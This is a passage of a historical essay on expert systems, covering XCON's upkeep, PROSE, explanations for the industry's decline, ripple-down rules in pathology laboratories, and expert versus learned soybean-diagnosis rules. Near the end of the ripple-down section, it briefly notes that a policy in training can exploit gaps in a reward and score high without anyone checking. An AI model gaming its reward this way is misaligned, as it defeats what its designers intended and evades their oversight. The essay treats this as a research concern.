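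These successes may also have caused later problems. The rules for customer-specific requirements took effect at the right moment, changed the working memory, and let the old rules continue from there. Adding a feature this way is easy, but someone reading the old rules can no longer tell what will happen. Soloway and colleagues acknowledged that XCON's results were still satisfactory in 1987, but the program was getting harder to change.

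### What upkeep cost and what XCON saved

Getting XCON ready for use took less than one person-year, but in 1980 Digital set up a 12-person group to maintain and extend it. Besides the manager, five people worked on the rules, three collected component descriptions, and three worked on how the factories and other departments would use the program. McDermott had warned Digital not to expect a finished product, because an expert program, like a human expert, is never finished.

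McDermott reported that the people who worked on the rules each needed about three months to become proficient in XCON's programming language, and could then make suitable changes. But Polit recalled that most of the group were engineers with no AI expertise, who needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over maintenance. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules. When Digital acquired XSEL, a related program that helped sales staff put orders together, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train another group.

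Digital then set up a formal training program, which began with a 14-week course in AI. Trainees then spent nine months as apprentices, building expert systems at a university or in one of Digital's own groups. The program was meant to produce people who could support such systems, not researchers. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Even so, XCON made money for Digital. It was saving the company $25 million a year, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of teaching notes, gives the same figure and adds that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. It is unclear whether the $25 million is net of maintenance costs. If it isn't, Digital would have had to spend about $8,000 on each of the 3,100 rules that changed in a year to cancel out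 the savings. That seems a lot for an average edit, even with testing.

Maintenance may have contributed to the wider decline of expert systems, but it did not make XCON a bad investment. Digital could spread the cost over thousands of orders a year, and each mistake XCON prevented saved the factory time. The same upkeep would be much harder to justify for a program that people rarely used, or for a reward function that somebody has to keep revising for a single training run.

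### RIME and PROSE

In response, Digital created a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. Yen and colleagues call maintaining the old version a "nightmare" and say a major difficulty with large rule bases was that nobody had clearly specified what each rule was for. Clancey had made a similar complaint about MYCIN's rules.

XCON had also become too complex for one person to maintain. Digital's work on RIME included ways to divide the rules into modules, so that each maintainer could specialize in part of the product range.

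Soloway and colleagues compared the two versions in 1987, while Digital was still writing the new one, to assess RIME's potential to make maintenance easier. Co-author Judith Bachant worked on XCON at Digital. Their paper is therefore an informed forecast by people close to the project. A comparison of how long similar changes took before and after the rewrite would be better evidence.

AT&T took a different approach with PROSE, a program that configured telephone equipment. Its engineers mostly described what a valid product looks like and left the steps for assembling an order to other software. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), give the example of a shelf with seven slots, which hold two kinds of circuit pack. Interface packs carry telephone lines and monitoring packs check the signals. The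 description includes two formulas:

interface packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs

interface packs = (lines ÷ 28) − common packs

A common pack supplies power and other shared functions, and a shelf has at most one. Suppose a customer wants 196 lines, one common pack and two monitoring packs. The second formula requires 196 ÷ 28 − 1 = 6 interface packs, but the first allows only 7 − 2 = 5. PROSE reports the conflict and lets the user decide what to give up. AT&T used the same description to price orders, prepare them for the factory, and check configurations that customers had worked out themselves.

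PROSE's builders kept rules because AT&T's product experts were used to thinking in "compatibility rules". The formulas above are two examples, but these rules only limit what counts as a valid shelf. As soon as an engineer loaded new descriptions, the software checked them against the existing ones and flagged contradictions. This exposed many errors before any customer placed an order.

To price an order, PROSE searched for configurations that would fit in one equipment frame, then two, and so on, and stopped at the smallest number that worked. In the invented example, a search like this would avoid the unwanted second cabinet by putting the heavy drive on the top shelf and the controller on the bottom, but only if the engineer had written the advice about heavy drives as a preference. If the engineer had written it as a strict limit, the search would still add the second cabinet.

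This makes PROSE a closer parallel to a reward function than XCON is. People wrote down what a good result looks like, including that fewer frames are better, and a search found a way to produce it. PROSE was much nearer the WHAT end of Feigenbaum's spectrum. If such systems were hard to maintain mainly because people had to write down the steps of a job, PROSE should have needed far fewer changes.

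Wright and colleagues report that the rate of change for some AT&T products approached XCON's, which they put at 40 to 50 percent a year. AT&T kept changing its equipment to suit the market, so the product descriptions had to change too. This suggests that much of XCON's upkeep came from changes in Digital's product range and would have been necessary in any format, including a reward function.

PROSE seems to have reduced the work needed for each change. Soon after its first release, AT&T made sweeping changes to the product that PROSE configured. The engineers updated the description, and the pricing, engineering and customer service versions all had the new information at once, with no changes to the software that connected them to the description. This evidence comes from PROSE's own builders, who give no figures for hours spent on maintenance, and the program had been in use for only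 about three years.

It also still needed knowledge engineers. Product experts could follow the descriptions with a little help from someone who knew the language, and often corrected misunderstandings as they read. But most were not programmers, and in 1993 AT&T was still working on tools that would let them make the changes themselves.

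## Why expert systems declined: the competing explanations

Digital spent $2.7 million a year, in 1987 dollars, on maintaining XCON. Feigenbaum gives this figure in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting between historians and people who had built or sold expert systems. Maintenance cost only about a ninth of what XCON reportedly saved, so the expert systems that failed probably had problems besides maintenance.

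The industry shrank. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, notes that forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that size. Many vendors failed or reorganized, and major companies cut back or gave up. Some programs survived. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, although people are more likely to write about their successes. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of organizations in Britain, found very little use of the technology, often for routine work.

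### Do experts have rules to give?

Feigenbaum compared expertise to tying a shoe. A child thinks hard about each step, but an adult ties the shoe without thinking because the knowledge is now "compiled". On this view, the rules are still in the expert's head, and the knowledge engineer has to get them out.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought experts had no such rules to extract. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* compares the knowledge engineer to Socrates, who asked Euthyphro, a religious expert, how to recognize piety. Euthyphro could give examples but no rule that held. Feigenbaum had met the same response from experts, who agreed with a rule he suggested, then added that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't true. He complained that knowledge then "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

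The Dreyfus brothers' theory is that people start with rules and leave them behind as they gain skill. A new driver learns to shift into second gear at ten miles an hour, which only requires reading a dial. With practice, the driver also learns to shift up when the engine sounds as if it is racing, a sound that people learn from examples because words do not capture it. A competent driver has too many such cues to attend to, and copes by choosing a plan and ignoring whatever doesn't bear on it. A proficient driver sees at once what matters but still has to work out what to do, while an expert acts without having to work it out. Experts can still recall and follow their old rules, but doing so makes their performance halting and clumsy again. If this is right, a knowledge engineer who presses an expert for rules will mostly collect ones that the expert no longer uses.

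Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, offer several kinds of evidence that experts don't work by following rules. Experts act too quickly and easily to be working through a chain of rules, and trying to elicit their theories is extremely frustrating. Neural networks can behave with some intelligence although nobody can read their workings as rules. They also say that even the most complicated expert systems had failed to reach true expert level wherever people could check the quality of the results. They concede that none of this proves the opposing view wrong.

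MYCIN's results against the Stanford specialists count against the last claim, unless the doctors who wrote up the cases had already done the part that takes expertise. The sociologist Harry Collins argued more generally that expert systems work because the people around them supply the missing skill, both in deciding what to type in and in interpreting what comes out. He had studied scientists trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded from published papers alone, without contact with someone who had already built one. He later helped build an expert system about growing semiconductor crystals.

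There is some evidence that experts can state more than this suggests. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* describes an informal experiment at a firm called Expertech, where 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four common conditions. By the end, they thought they could agree on draft rule bases. But agreement on a draft is a weak test. XCON's experts also believed they had explained everything until they saw the program's mistakes.

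The Dreyfus argument also applies to reward functions. Speed and distance from the car in front are the sort of features a driving instructor gives a beginner. Training could in principle produce a policy with an expert's fluency, since nobody has to write the policy's rules. But if the reward lists only what a beginner can measure, the policy will become skilled at meeting a beginner's standard of good driving.

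Learning from examples doesn't entirely solve this. In the 1992 paper, the brothers retell a legend about an army project to train a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well on the original photographs but failed on new ones. All the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without were taken on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The story may not be true, but the brothers are right that examples alone do not determine which features a learning system will pick up, and that the designer still has to choose how to represent each situation.

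### What Forsythe saw in the laboratories

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories to find out how they drew knowledge from experts and what they took knowledge to be. Roy summarizes her findings in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student paper for a history of computing course at MIT.

The engineers took it for granted that knowledge was something experts had and novices lacked, and that it was stored in an expert's head in roughly the form of the rules they meant to write. They therefore relied on interviews, which bring out only what a person is aware of knowing. They did not watch the experts at work to compare what they did with what they said. Most projects used a single expert and treated that person's answers as representative of the whole field. Forsythe thought that this left out common sense,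 habits and the knowledge that belongs to a workplace rather than to any one employee.

For example, the XCON team might have learned from a few days of watching orders arrive at the factory that nobody there wanted XCON to add missing parts to incomplete orders.

This makes Forsythe's explanation more hopeful than the Dreyfus one, because engineers who are asking the wrong people in the wrong setting can learn to do it better. If experts have no rules, as the Dreyfus explanation holds, better interviews will only produce better-organized beginner's rules. Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, evidently thought Forsythe's explanation worth pursuing, because the two worked on it together. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) describes mistakes that knowledge engineers made in both their interviewing technique and their basic approach.

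Roy objects that the engineers' narrow view probably came from their tools. People who can store knowledge only as formal rules will come to think of knowledge as formal rules, while AI researchers elsewhere knew that any representation of knowledge leaves something out. Either way, Forsythe's fieldwork is good evidence about how elicitation went wrong but weaker evidence about why the industry shrank, because she observed research groups, and a company can drop a program for reasons unrelated to what its rules omit.

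### Why companies stopped using programs that worked

Gill tracked down an important subset of the commercial expert systems in a 1987 catalog by telephone and collected detailed information on each. By 1992, companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third were still thriving.

Gill found that expert systems died mainly for managerial reasons: users did not accept the system, the developers left, the company could not manage the change from development to maintenance, or its priorities shifted. Most of the systems that died had not failed technically or missed their economic targets. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder et al., 2002) describes a similar case in product packaging, where a group went back to its old way of working despite the program's clear benefits.

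Gill's results are the best evidence against the idea that a knowledge bottleneck caused expert systems to decline, but they call for caution because some of his managerial reasons overlap with upkeep. Losing a developer is much more serious if the rules need constant changes and nobody else understands them. Trouble moving a system into maintenance is an upkeep problem almost by definition, even if better management would have solved it.

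The other reason is that the catalog listed applications companies had already built, so it probably left out projects that failed because nobody could get the knowledge out of the experts. Gill's survey can therefore show why finished systems were abandoned, but not how many systems were never built because of problems with elicitation.

Three engineers at Nokia later followed eight of their own systems for more than a decade. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, chose them because they had lasted, so the group should look healthier than average. Even here several of the four difficulties appear, alongside problems of other kinds:

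| System | Job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | A prototype was fairly easy to build, but the design rules were hard to update. Only the graphical interface survived. |
| CabCon | Designing cables | The rules could not produce enough kinds of cable, and users had no easy way to correct the results. It never got much beyond trials. |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Users mostly ignored the automatic scheduling and moved tasks around by hand. It became a commercial product. |
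| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Nokia used it for several hundred deliveries, then stopped when its fixed-line exchange business declined. |

RFT had an upkeep problem, and CabCon had a coverage problem that its clumsy interface made worse. DXCON was slow, with some operations taking half an hour, but it ended because the product it configured became less important, so better rules would not have saved it.

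Nurminen and colleagues concluded that systems did best when they left the hard parts to an expert user. Such a system can have gaps, because the expert will notice a poor result and fix it.

### What the builders blamed

At the Computer History Museum meeting, the moderator Burton Grad kept asking why databases had grown into an enormous industry and expert systems had not. The historian Thomas Haigh said that most of the companies seemed to have had customers and annual revenues of $10 million to $30 million before they ran into trouble. He had expected to hear about companies that never had a real business.

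Haigh argued that these companies had set out to sell an engine, as database companies did, but found themselves selling a service. Customers could use a database for payroll or parts, but those who bought an empty expert system still needed somebody to fill it with knowledge. Haigh called the products software "designed by geniuses to be used by geniuses", and few people could add the knowledge well.

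Several of the builders' stories support this. Douglas Lenat, who had advised the vendor Inference, recalled that customers began by turning off the advanced features of its main product because they did not understand them. Denny Brown of Teknowledge described a program for the lending arm of General Motors that checked car dealers' accounts for signs of fraud or mismanagement. Only two people at the lender knew how to do this, and they could not keep up. Shortly before a test version was ready, one dealer's bankruptcy cost the lender $8 million. When the team ran the program on that dealer's earlier accounts, it detected the problem months in advance. The program was clearly useful, but Brown said that such projects required Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI, and that getting the knowledge was difficult.

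Paul Harmon, who had edited a newsletter about the industry, thought demand had been too low. Academics ran many of the companies that sold the most expensive tools, but other people sold tools for personal computers and mainframes, and the whole market faded at about the same time. Businesses had not asked for expert systems in the 30 years since. Another historian, David Grier, searched the business literature during the meeting and found almost nothing about capturing expertise from before 1970 or so. He wondered whether these products had ever met an existing need.

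Grad then asked whether everyone agreed that the market had been too small. Lenat and Peter Friedland, a founder of the vendor IntelliCorp, disagreed. Friedland thought the companies had misjudged which markets to enter and when. Lenat said the tools had been too hard to use, and wished the field had first built expert systems that helped people build expert systems, as TEIRESIAS had started to do.

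They were defending their own field, but Harmon's evidence doesn't quite settle the matter either. Demand depends on price, and the price of an expert system included months of work by scarce specialists. In 1987 the head of Fujitsu's research laboratories, an AI enthusiast, gave Feigenbaum a message for his American colleagues: "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Businesses that would have bought expertise at a lower price may have decided that extracting it cost too much. If so, weak demand was partly a result of how hard it was to elicit knowledge from experts.

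Other explanations had less to do with knowledge. Feigenbaum said that AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract first-rate managers, and IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. Poor management probably explains some individual failures. But Haigh pointed out that database companies also had bad managers, including a chief executive who went to prison, and that someone was still bound to make a fortune selling databases.

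Brad Allen of Inference blamed the decline on early government money. His company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it had a product to ship, but the buyers were research groups trying something new, and they then decided it was too expensive or that they could do it themselves. The historian Colin Garvey asked whether funding had dried up when Japan's rival computing program stopped looking like a threat, and Feigenbaum said it had not.

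Computer departments were another obstacle. Feigenbaum tried to persuade Shell to move an expert system from its research group into everyday use, but the manager of the company's computers refused to install Lisp, the programming language the system needed. Herb Schorr, formerly of IBM, said his own company still struggled to connect its software to its customers' main systems. Any unfamiliar program would have had the same trouble, however good its knowledge was.

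### How much the four difficulties explain

Elicitation probably did more than the other three difficulties to keep the industry small. It made each system depend on rare and expensive people, so the business could not grow as the database business did. It explains much less about the systems in Gill's survey, whose builders had already obtained the knowledge they needed.

Upkeep did more harm to finished systems. Harmon estimated that a rule base would be out of date within a year or two if nobody maintained it, and according to notes Feigenbaum had brought to the meeting, customers were unwilling to pay for maintenance. Friedland thought the notes went too far. He argued that a company will pay to preserve knowledge when it is about to lose the only person who has it. He gave the example of a retiring master sergeant at Travis Air Force Base, whom the Air Force rehired as a consultant because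 cargo scheduling would have suffered so badly without him. The need for upkeep seems to have ended programs that were useful but not essential, which would include many that companies built to try out a new technology.

The evidence on coverage is more mixed. Gaps in coverage limited Nokia's CabCon and embarrassed MYCIN's builders, but a user who knows the job can often work around a gap.

Interaction between rules is the weakest candidate for a general cause. Software Memories' *AI memories*, by an analyst who worked with the vendors in the 1980s, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules among the technical reasons for the industry's failure. In the comments, a reader who had helped Digital take over XCON recalls that new rules would send the program into an endless loop, and the team would spend hours finding and fixing the cause before hitting another loop. Eventually they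 added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order, which gave up much of the original promise that the program would choose the best rule by itself.

But the same memoir says that only a few expert systems had thousands of rules. Most were much smaller, and a program with 50 rules has far fewer ways to go wrong. Interactions between rules could have made a large system like XCON very hard to work on without contributing much to the decline of the others.

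### Rules that companies had already written

One branch of the technology did well under another name. Banks and government agencies have thick manuals of rules for who qualifies for a loan or a benefit. Harmon told the 2018 meeting that in the 2000s many of them bought "business rules" software, which stores these rules in if-then form and applies them automatically. Wells Fargo reportedly had 300 people working on its rules. Many of the suppliers were old expert system companies that had spent the 1990s looking for other products to sell. Neuron Data, for example, became part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac.

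Harmon thought this kind of knowledge was very easy to capture because it was already in a rulebook, so nobody had to elicit it from an expert. The if-then format was much the same, and the rules still had to change whenever the law or the company's policy did. Removing most of the difficulty of elicitation seems to have made a large difference.

Other things had changed too. Business rules ran on ordinary computers inside ordinary software, so they avoided the obstacle that Feigenbaum met at Shell. A bank has to keep its lending policy current whether or not a computer applies it, so it was already paying for part of the upkeep. The survival of business rules is therefore consistent with both the commercial explanations and the elicitation explanation.

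MATIAS, one of the Nokia systems, analyzed farm loan applications at a Finnish bank. Most of the knowledge it needed was already written down in documents about loan policy and government subsidies, yet turning those documents into a program still took a few thousand if-then rules. The bank put MATIAS into regular use, but its builders found the rule base hard to check for errors and maintain.

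## Pathology laboratories: rules added one corrected case at a time

In 1984 the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney began using an expert system, GARVAN-ES1, to interpret thyroid tests. The program added a short comment to each laboratory report, such as "consistent with primary hypothyroidism" (an underactive thyroid), to help general practitioners understand the results. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reports that it was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. It grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and interpreted some 6,000 cases a year, according to *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* (Gaines and Compton).

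The program also became hard to maintain. *Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a listing of the rule base, shows how much the rules depended on one another. The program used the label "lothy" for patients with low thyroid hormone, and more than 20 rules referred to it, so changing its definition to correct one patient's report could alter many others. Somebody had typed "possibly wrong see ken" beside five of the rules.

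### Experts justify their answers

Paul Compton had helped build GARVAN-ES1, and in *Diabetes expert systems*, Compton and Jansen (1990) traced its maintenance problems to how experts respond when asked for a rule. They argued that "experts never report on how they reach a decision" but instead justify it, and that the justification changes with the context. A pathologist who has diagnosed an underactive thyroid might point to the low hormone levels when asked why the patient isn't healthy, but to a different test when asked why it isn't just the effect of some other illness. Both answers are good in context, but neither is a rule that works for every patient.

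Like the Dreyfus brothers, Compton and Jansen doubted that experts could report their reasoning, but they were more hopeful about expert systems. They thought an expert's justifications were accurate enough to build a program from, as long as the program used each one only in the context where the expert gave it. TEIRESIAS, the tool for correcting MYCIN, had already asked doctors for rules while they looked at a particular patient's case. But it then added each rule to MYCIN's shared set, where the rule could affect any patient whose details matched.

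"Never" is a strong word for a conclusion drawn largely from maintaining one program. Compton and Jansen's method depends only on the weaker claim that experts are better at explaining the difference between two cases than at stating a general rule.

### Three rules and three patients

The method is called ripple-down rules because each case passes down through rules and their exceptions. The rule base starts with a default answer, such as "no thyroid disorder". When the program misdiagnoses a patient, the expert supplies the right diagnosis. The program then shows the expert the stored case that led to the rule that gave the wrong answer, and the expert picks one or more features that distinguish the two cases. These features become the conditions of a new rule. The program adds the new rule as an exception to the old one, which is not edited or deleted, and stores the new case with it.

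Gaines and Compton give an example from a version of GARVAN-ES1 that Compton rebuilt in this way. It uses three measurements. T3 is a thyroid hormone, and the free thyroxine index, or FTI, estimates how much of the other main thyroid hormone the body can use. TSH is a hormone from the pituitary gland that tells the thyroid to work harder, so a high level suggests that the thyroid is failing. In plain words, the three rules are:

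- Rule 1: IF T3 is low, AND the FTI is low, THEN the thyroid is healthy and another illness has lowered the hormones.
- Rule 2 (an exception to Rule 1): IF TSH is high, THEN the thyroid is underactive.
- Rule 3 (an exception to Rule 2): IF the patient has another illness, THEN the patient may have both an underactive thyroid and another illness.

Each rule has one stored patient:

| | Patient A (Rule 1) | Patient B (Rule 2) | Patient C (Rule 3) |
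|---|---|---|---|
| T3 and FTI | Low | Low | Low |
| TSH | Normal | High | High |
| Another illness | Yes | No | Yes |

Before Rule 3 existed, Patient C met the conditions of Rules 1 and 2, so the program diagnosed an underactive thyroid and did not account for the other illness. The expert compared her with Patient B, who differed in several ways, including age group and whether TSH was only slightly high. The expert could have used all these differences to write a very narrow rule, but used only the other illness.

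Rule 3's only condition is that the patient has another illness. Patient B doesn't, so she keeps her diagnosis. Patient A does, but the program stops at Rule 2 because her TSH is normal, so it never tests Rule 3 on her. In a conventional rule base, Rule 3 would have changed Patient A's diagnosis unless its author had remembered to add the conditions about hormones.

A rule can have several exceptions, which the program tries in order. Another patient had no TSH result, so Rule 2 didn't apply and the program gave her Rule 1's answer. The expert added a second exception to Rule 1 for patients like her, with a comment that the laboratory needs a TSH result to tell the two conditions apart.

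The method does not warn the expert about every report that a new rule changes. Suppose the program had correctly diagnosed a fourth patient under Rule 2, and she also had another illness that did not belong in the comment. Rule 3 would now change her report without warning the expert, because the program stored only Patient B with Rule 2. Still, Rule 3 can affect only patients who would otherwise have come under Rule 2. An engineer working on XCON had no such limit on where to look for side effects.

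### A rule base without a knowledge engineer

St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used the method in a program called PEIRS, which commented on a much wider range of laboratory tests. A staff pathologist added over 950 rules in nine months as part of the job, without programming skills or help from a knowledge engineer. Digital, by comparison, trained its maintainers for about a year.

PEIRS grew to about 2,400 rules and covered about a quarter of the hospital's chemical pathology, according to Compton, Ramadan and colleagues in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, puts the total closer to 2,000, including about 200 rules that the builders wrote before routine use began. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day.

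The hospital used PEIRS for about four years, then installed a new information system that could not send cases to PEIRS and receive its comments. Like most of the abandoned programs in Gill's survey, PEIRS had not failed technically.

Members of the PEIRS group then helped found Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method to other laboratories. The company logged how pathologists used its software at a large private pathology business with laboratories across Australia and Asia. The log covers seven of the 20 rule bases they had built, and *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of slides from the University of New South Wales, gives the totals. The pathologists added 16,558 rules while the software interpreted 6,302,456 cases, or about one rule for every 380 cases. Adding the rules took 353 hours, or about 77 seconds per rule.

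The appendix also describes a rule base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and at most about ten hours in each later year. The largest rule base in use had about 16,000 rules, more than twice as many as XCON had in 1987.

### What the 77 seconds leave out

Published times for conventional rules are much longer. The figure for GARVAN-ES1 in the table assumes an eight-hour day.

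| Rule base | Method | Time per rule |
|---|---|---|
| PUFF | Conventional | Under 55 minutes of the expert's time |
| GARVAN-ES1 | Conventional | About 4 hours (two rules a day) |
| GARVAN-ES1, rebuilt | Ripple-down | 6 minutes (ten rules an hour) |
| PEIRS | Ripple-down | 3 minutes |
| Seven commercial rule bases | Ripple-down | 77 seconds |

The two GARVAN-ES1 figures make the best comparison, because they concern the same tests and diagnoses. They suggest that ripple-down rules were about 40 times as fast. But anyone rebuilding a system has an advantage, because the original builders have already worked out which diagnoses and features it needs.

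The rules are also shorter. Those in the rebuilt system averaged 1.3 conditions each, whereas MYCIN's rule for *Bacteroides* had five. An exception can be this short because it applies only after the rules above it have matched.

*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* explains that adding a rule is quick because the pathologist has already noticed what is wrong with the comment and only has to select the relevant features on the screen. The 77 seconds therefore do not include most of the thinking time. The method still saves time, since pathologists have to read reports anyway, whereas PUFF's expert had to set aside time to be questioned.

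Most of these figures come from people with a stake in the method. Compton is one of its inventors and owns a small share of Pacific Knowledge Systems, which collected the commercial data. The slides give no reason for choosing those seven rule bases out of 20. But even if the true average were ten times as high, adding a rule would take about 13 minutes, far less than under the old method.

Richards reports that customers' rule bases kept growing even after the company began charging by use, which is better evidence that the method works.

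### Where the old difficulties came back

Ripple-down rules came closest to removing interaction between rules. In a task such as commenting on a thyroid test, a new rule can change only the answers that one old rule gave. A reward function could have similar exceptions. A rule that a car on the hard shoulder earns zero would fix that gap in the driving reward without changing the scores of cars on the road, whereas a new weight on speed would change them all. However, the engineer would still have to retrain the policy, which might then drive differently even in situations where the scores had not changed.

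Rules interact again when they share definitions. In *Thyroid Hormone Rules*, TSH counts as high above 6, and a patient counts as sick if the doctor's note contains a word such as "fever" or "stroke", or if the patient is over 70. If a laboratory changed one of these definitions, patients could move from one diagnosis to another throughout the rule base, even if the experts had placed their exceptions carefully. Richards describes a similar problem in a later version of the method that let experts define and reuse concepts. Changing one concept could make the rest of the rule base inconsistent.

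The problem also returns when one part of an answer depends on another. XCON had to work in cycles because the position of one component limited where the next could go. The basic ripple-down method needs only a single pass through the rules, and Compton, Preston and colleagues say in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that this makes it fairly simple to keep old cases on the same path. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues later extended the method to choosing the components of a chemical analysis, where the choices do affect one another, and reported surprisingly good results, but a pathology comment is still a much easier case.

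The method made elicitation much easier, partly because pathology reports come with their features already defined. *Thyroid Data from the Garvan Institute of Medical Research, Sydney* describes each patient with the same 29 items, such as age, sex and whether the patient takes thyroid medication. An expert can look down the list for items that distinguish two patients. Someone still has to create that list, and Richards says a knowledge engineer will probably help with this at the start. According to the University of New South Wales slides, adding knowledge takes much longer and produces many more rules if the list is unsuitable. The method also needs no weights, which Abbeel and Ng found hard to set when writing a driving reward. It would help less with a quality such as good judgement in an answer, for which nobody has a list of measurements.

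When two patients have the same recorded features but need different diagnoses, the expert can add a feature that tells them apart. Gaines and Compton point out that a program learning rules from a fixed table of data cannot do this.

A learning program can write more compact rules than experts do. Knowledge in one branch of a ripple-down rule base is not available in another, so experts sometimes have to enter the same thing twice. Compton's rebuilt thyroid system had 550 rules with 731 conditions in total, while Gaines and Compton's learning algorithm, Induct, matched all 9,514 cases in the same data with 174 rules and 478 conditions. When the researchers held back some of the cases for testing, the hand-written rules got 2.8 percent of them wrong and Induct's rules 2.3 percent. These may not all be medical errors, because GARVAN-ES1 had supplied the diagnoses in a larger set of Garvan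 cases, and a test on such data measures agreement with that older program.

Gaines and Compton suggested a hybrid design, in which experts write the first rules while data are scarce and an algorithm tidies up the rule base once enough cases exist. IBM researchers found some evidence for keeping the experts involved when they compared ripple-down rules with learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All the methods did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole country.

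Experts could add a rule in a minute or two, but the rules still needed upkeep. Gaines and Compton divided ten years of thyroid cases into eight successive groups and used Induct to learn rules from the first. These rules were wrong on 4.3 percent of the second group and 12.3 percent of the last. The researchers linked the largest disruption, in 1984, to changes in the hospital's procedures. The same changes would have affected hand-written rules, so experts would have had to keep adding new ones.

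The method helps least with coverage, because rules are added only after somebody notices a mistake. At St Vincent's, a pathologist checked PEIRS's comments before they went out. Across Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers, more than 80 percent of patient-specific reports now go out unchecked, so a wrong comment may never lead to a new rule. The slides on the seven commercial rule bases give an error rate of 0.2 percent, with a question mark beside the word "error". Pathologists added rules for about 0.26 percent of cases, a similar rate, so the 0.2 percent may include only the errors they caught.

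Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to make the program flag cases it might get wrong. It recorded the values of each feature among patients whose cases had followed the same path through the rules, and gave a warning when a new patient's value fell outside them. In an early test that rebuilt 600 medical rules by hand, the program warned about every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, it missed some errors. The program checked each feature separately, so it could miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. *Paul Compton's home page* still lists recognizing cases outside a system's competence as a research aim.

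Noticing mistakes is harder still for people who write rewards, even if they revise rubrics during training. A pathologist sees errors during ordinary work, and patients' test results do not adapt to the rules. A policy in training can produce far more behavior than anyone has time to read, and when it exploits a gap in the reward, it scores high, so nobody has a reason to check that behavior.

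## Soybeans, checkers and chess: expert features with learned weights

Pathologists who used ripple-down rules chose both the features and the rules. In another hybrid design, people choose only the features, and a program learns from data how to combine them. This would have suited Abbeel and Ng, who could list what a driver trades off but could not set the weights. Researchers have tried this design since the 1950s, and some compared it directly with rules that experts wrote.

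### Two sets of rules for the same soybeans

In the 1970s Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues built two rule bases for diagnosing soybean diseases, one from what plant pathologists told them and one from examples. Michalski and Richard Chilausky published the best-known comparison of the two in 1980. In 1983 *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, described the resulting program and how it performed on 340 diseased plants.

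The team, which included plant pathologists, chose 41 features that a grower could check in the field without a microscope, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. For the first rule base, the team wrote down how the pathologists said they diagnosed diseases. In each rule, significant conditions supplied 80 percent of the score and confirmatory conditions supplied the rest.

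For powdery mildew, the significant conditions are that it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. The confirmatory conditions are low rainfall and a temperature that is at least normal. A mildewed plant found in August, in normal weather, meets all three significant conditions and one of the two confirmatory ones:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

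The same plant scores 0.79 for downy mildew, so the program lists powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower surface, downy mildew would score 0.9 and powdery mildew only 0.64, just below the cutoff of 0.65.

A learning program derived the second rule base from several hundred plants that pathologists had already diagnosed, without human instructions on how to combine the features.

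| Result on 340 plants | Pathologists' rules | Rules learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The pathologists had supplied the diagnoses as well as the rules, so the first row shows how far the rules they stated fell short of the diagnoses they made. The rules failed to rank the right disease first in more than a quarter of cases, but they almost always listed it. The pathologists evidently knew which symptoms indicated which disease, and their rules went wrong mainly in ranking diseases that looked alike.

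The researchers were partly to blame, because they assumed the same 80/20 split for every disease. The written rules may also have contained simple mistakes. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on a note by Marion Edwards, who had checked the published rules against a public collection of soybean cases. One rule required low rainfall for a type of root rot, but all ten plants with that disease had grown in high rainfall. The public cases differ from the ones Michalski used and contain contradictions, so this is only weak evidence that someone reversed an inequality.

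*Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) describes an earlier round of the experiment, from 1976, in which rules from the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen diagnosed 83 percent of 376 new cases correctly, while the learned rules got only one wrong. Jacobsen then worked hard on his rules and raised their accuracy to 93 percent, which closed more than half of the gap. He then gave up on them and adopted the learned rules for reference.

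### A way round the bottleneck

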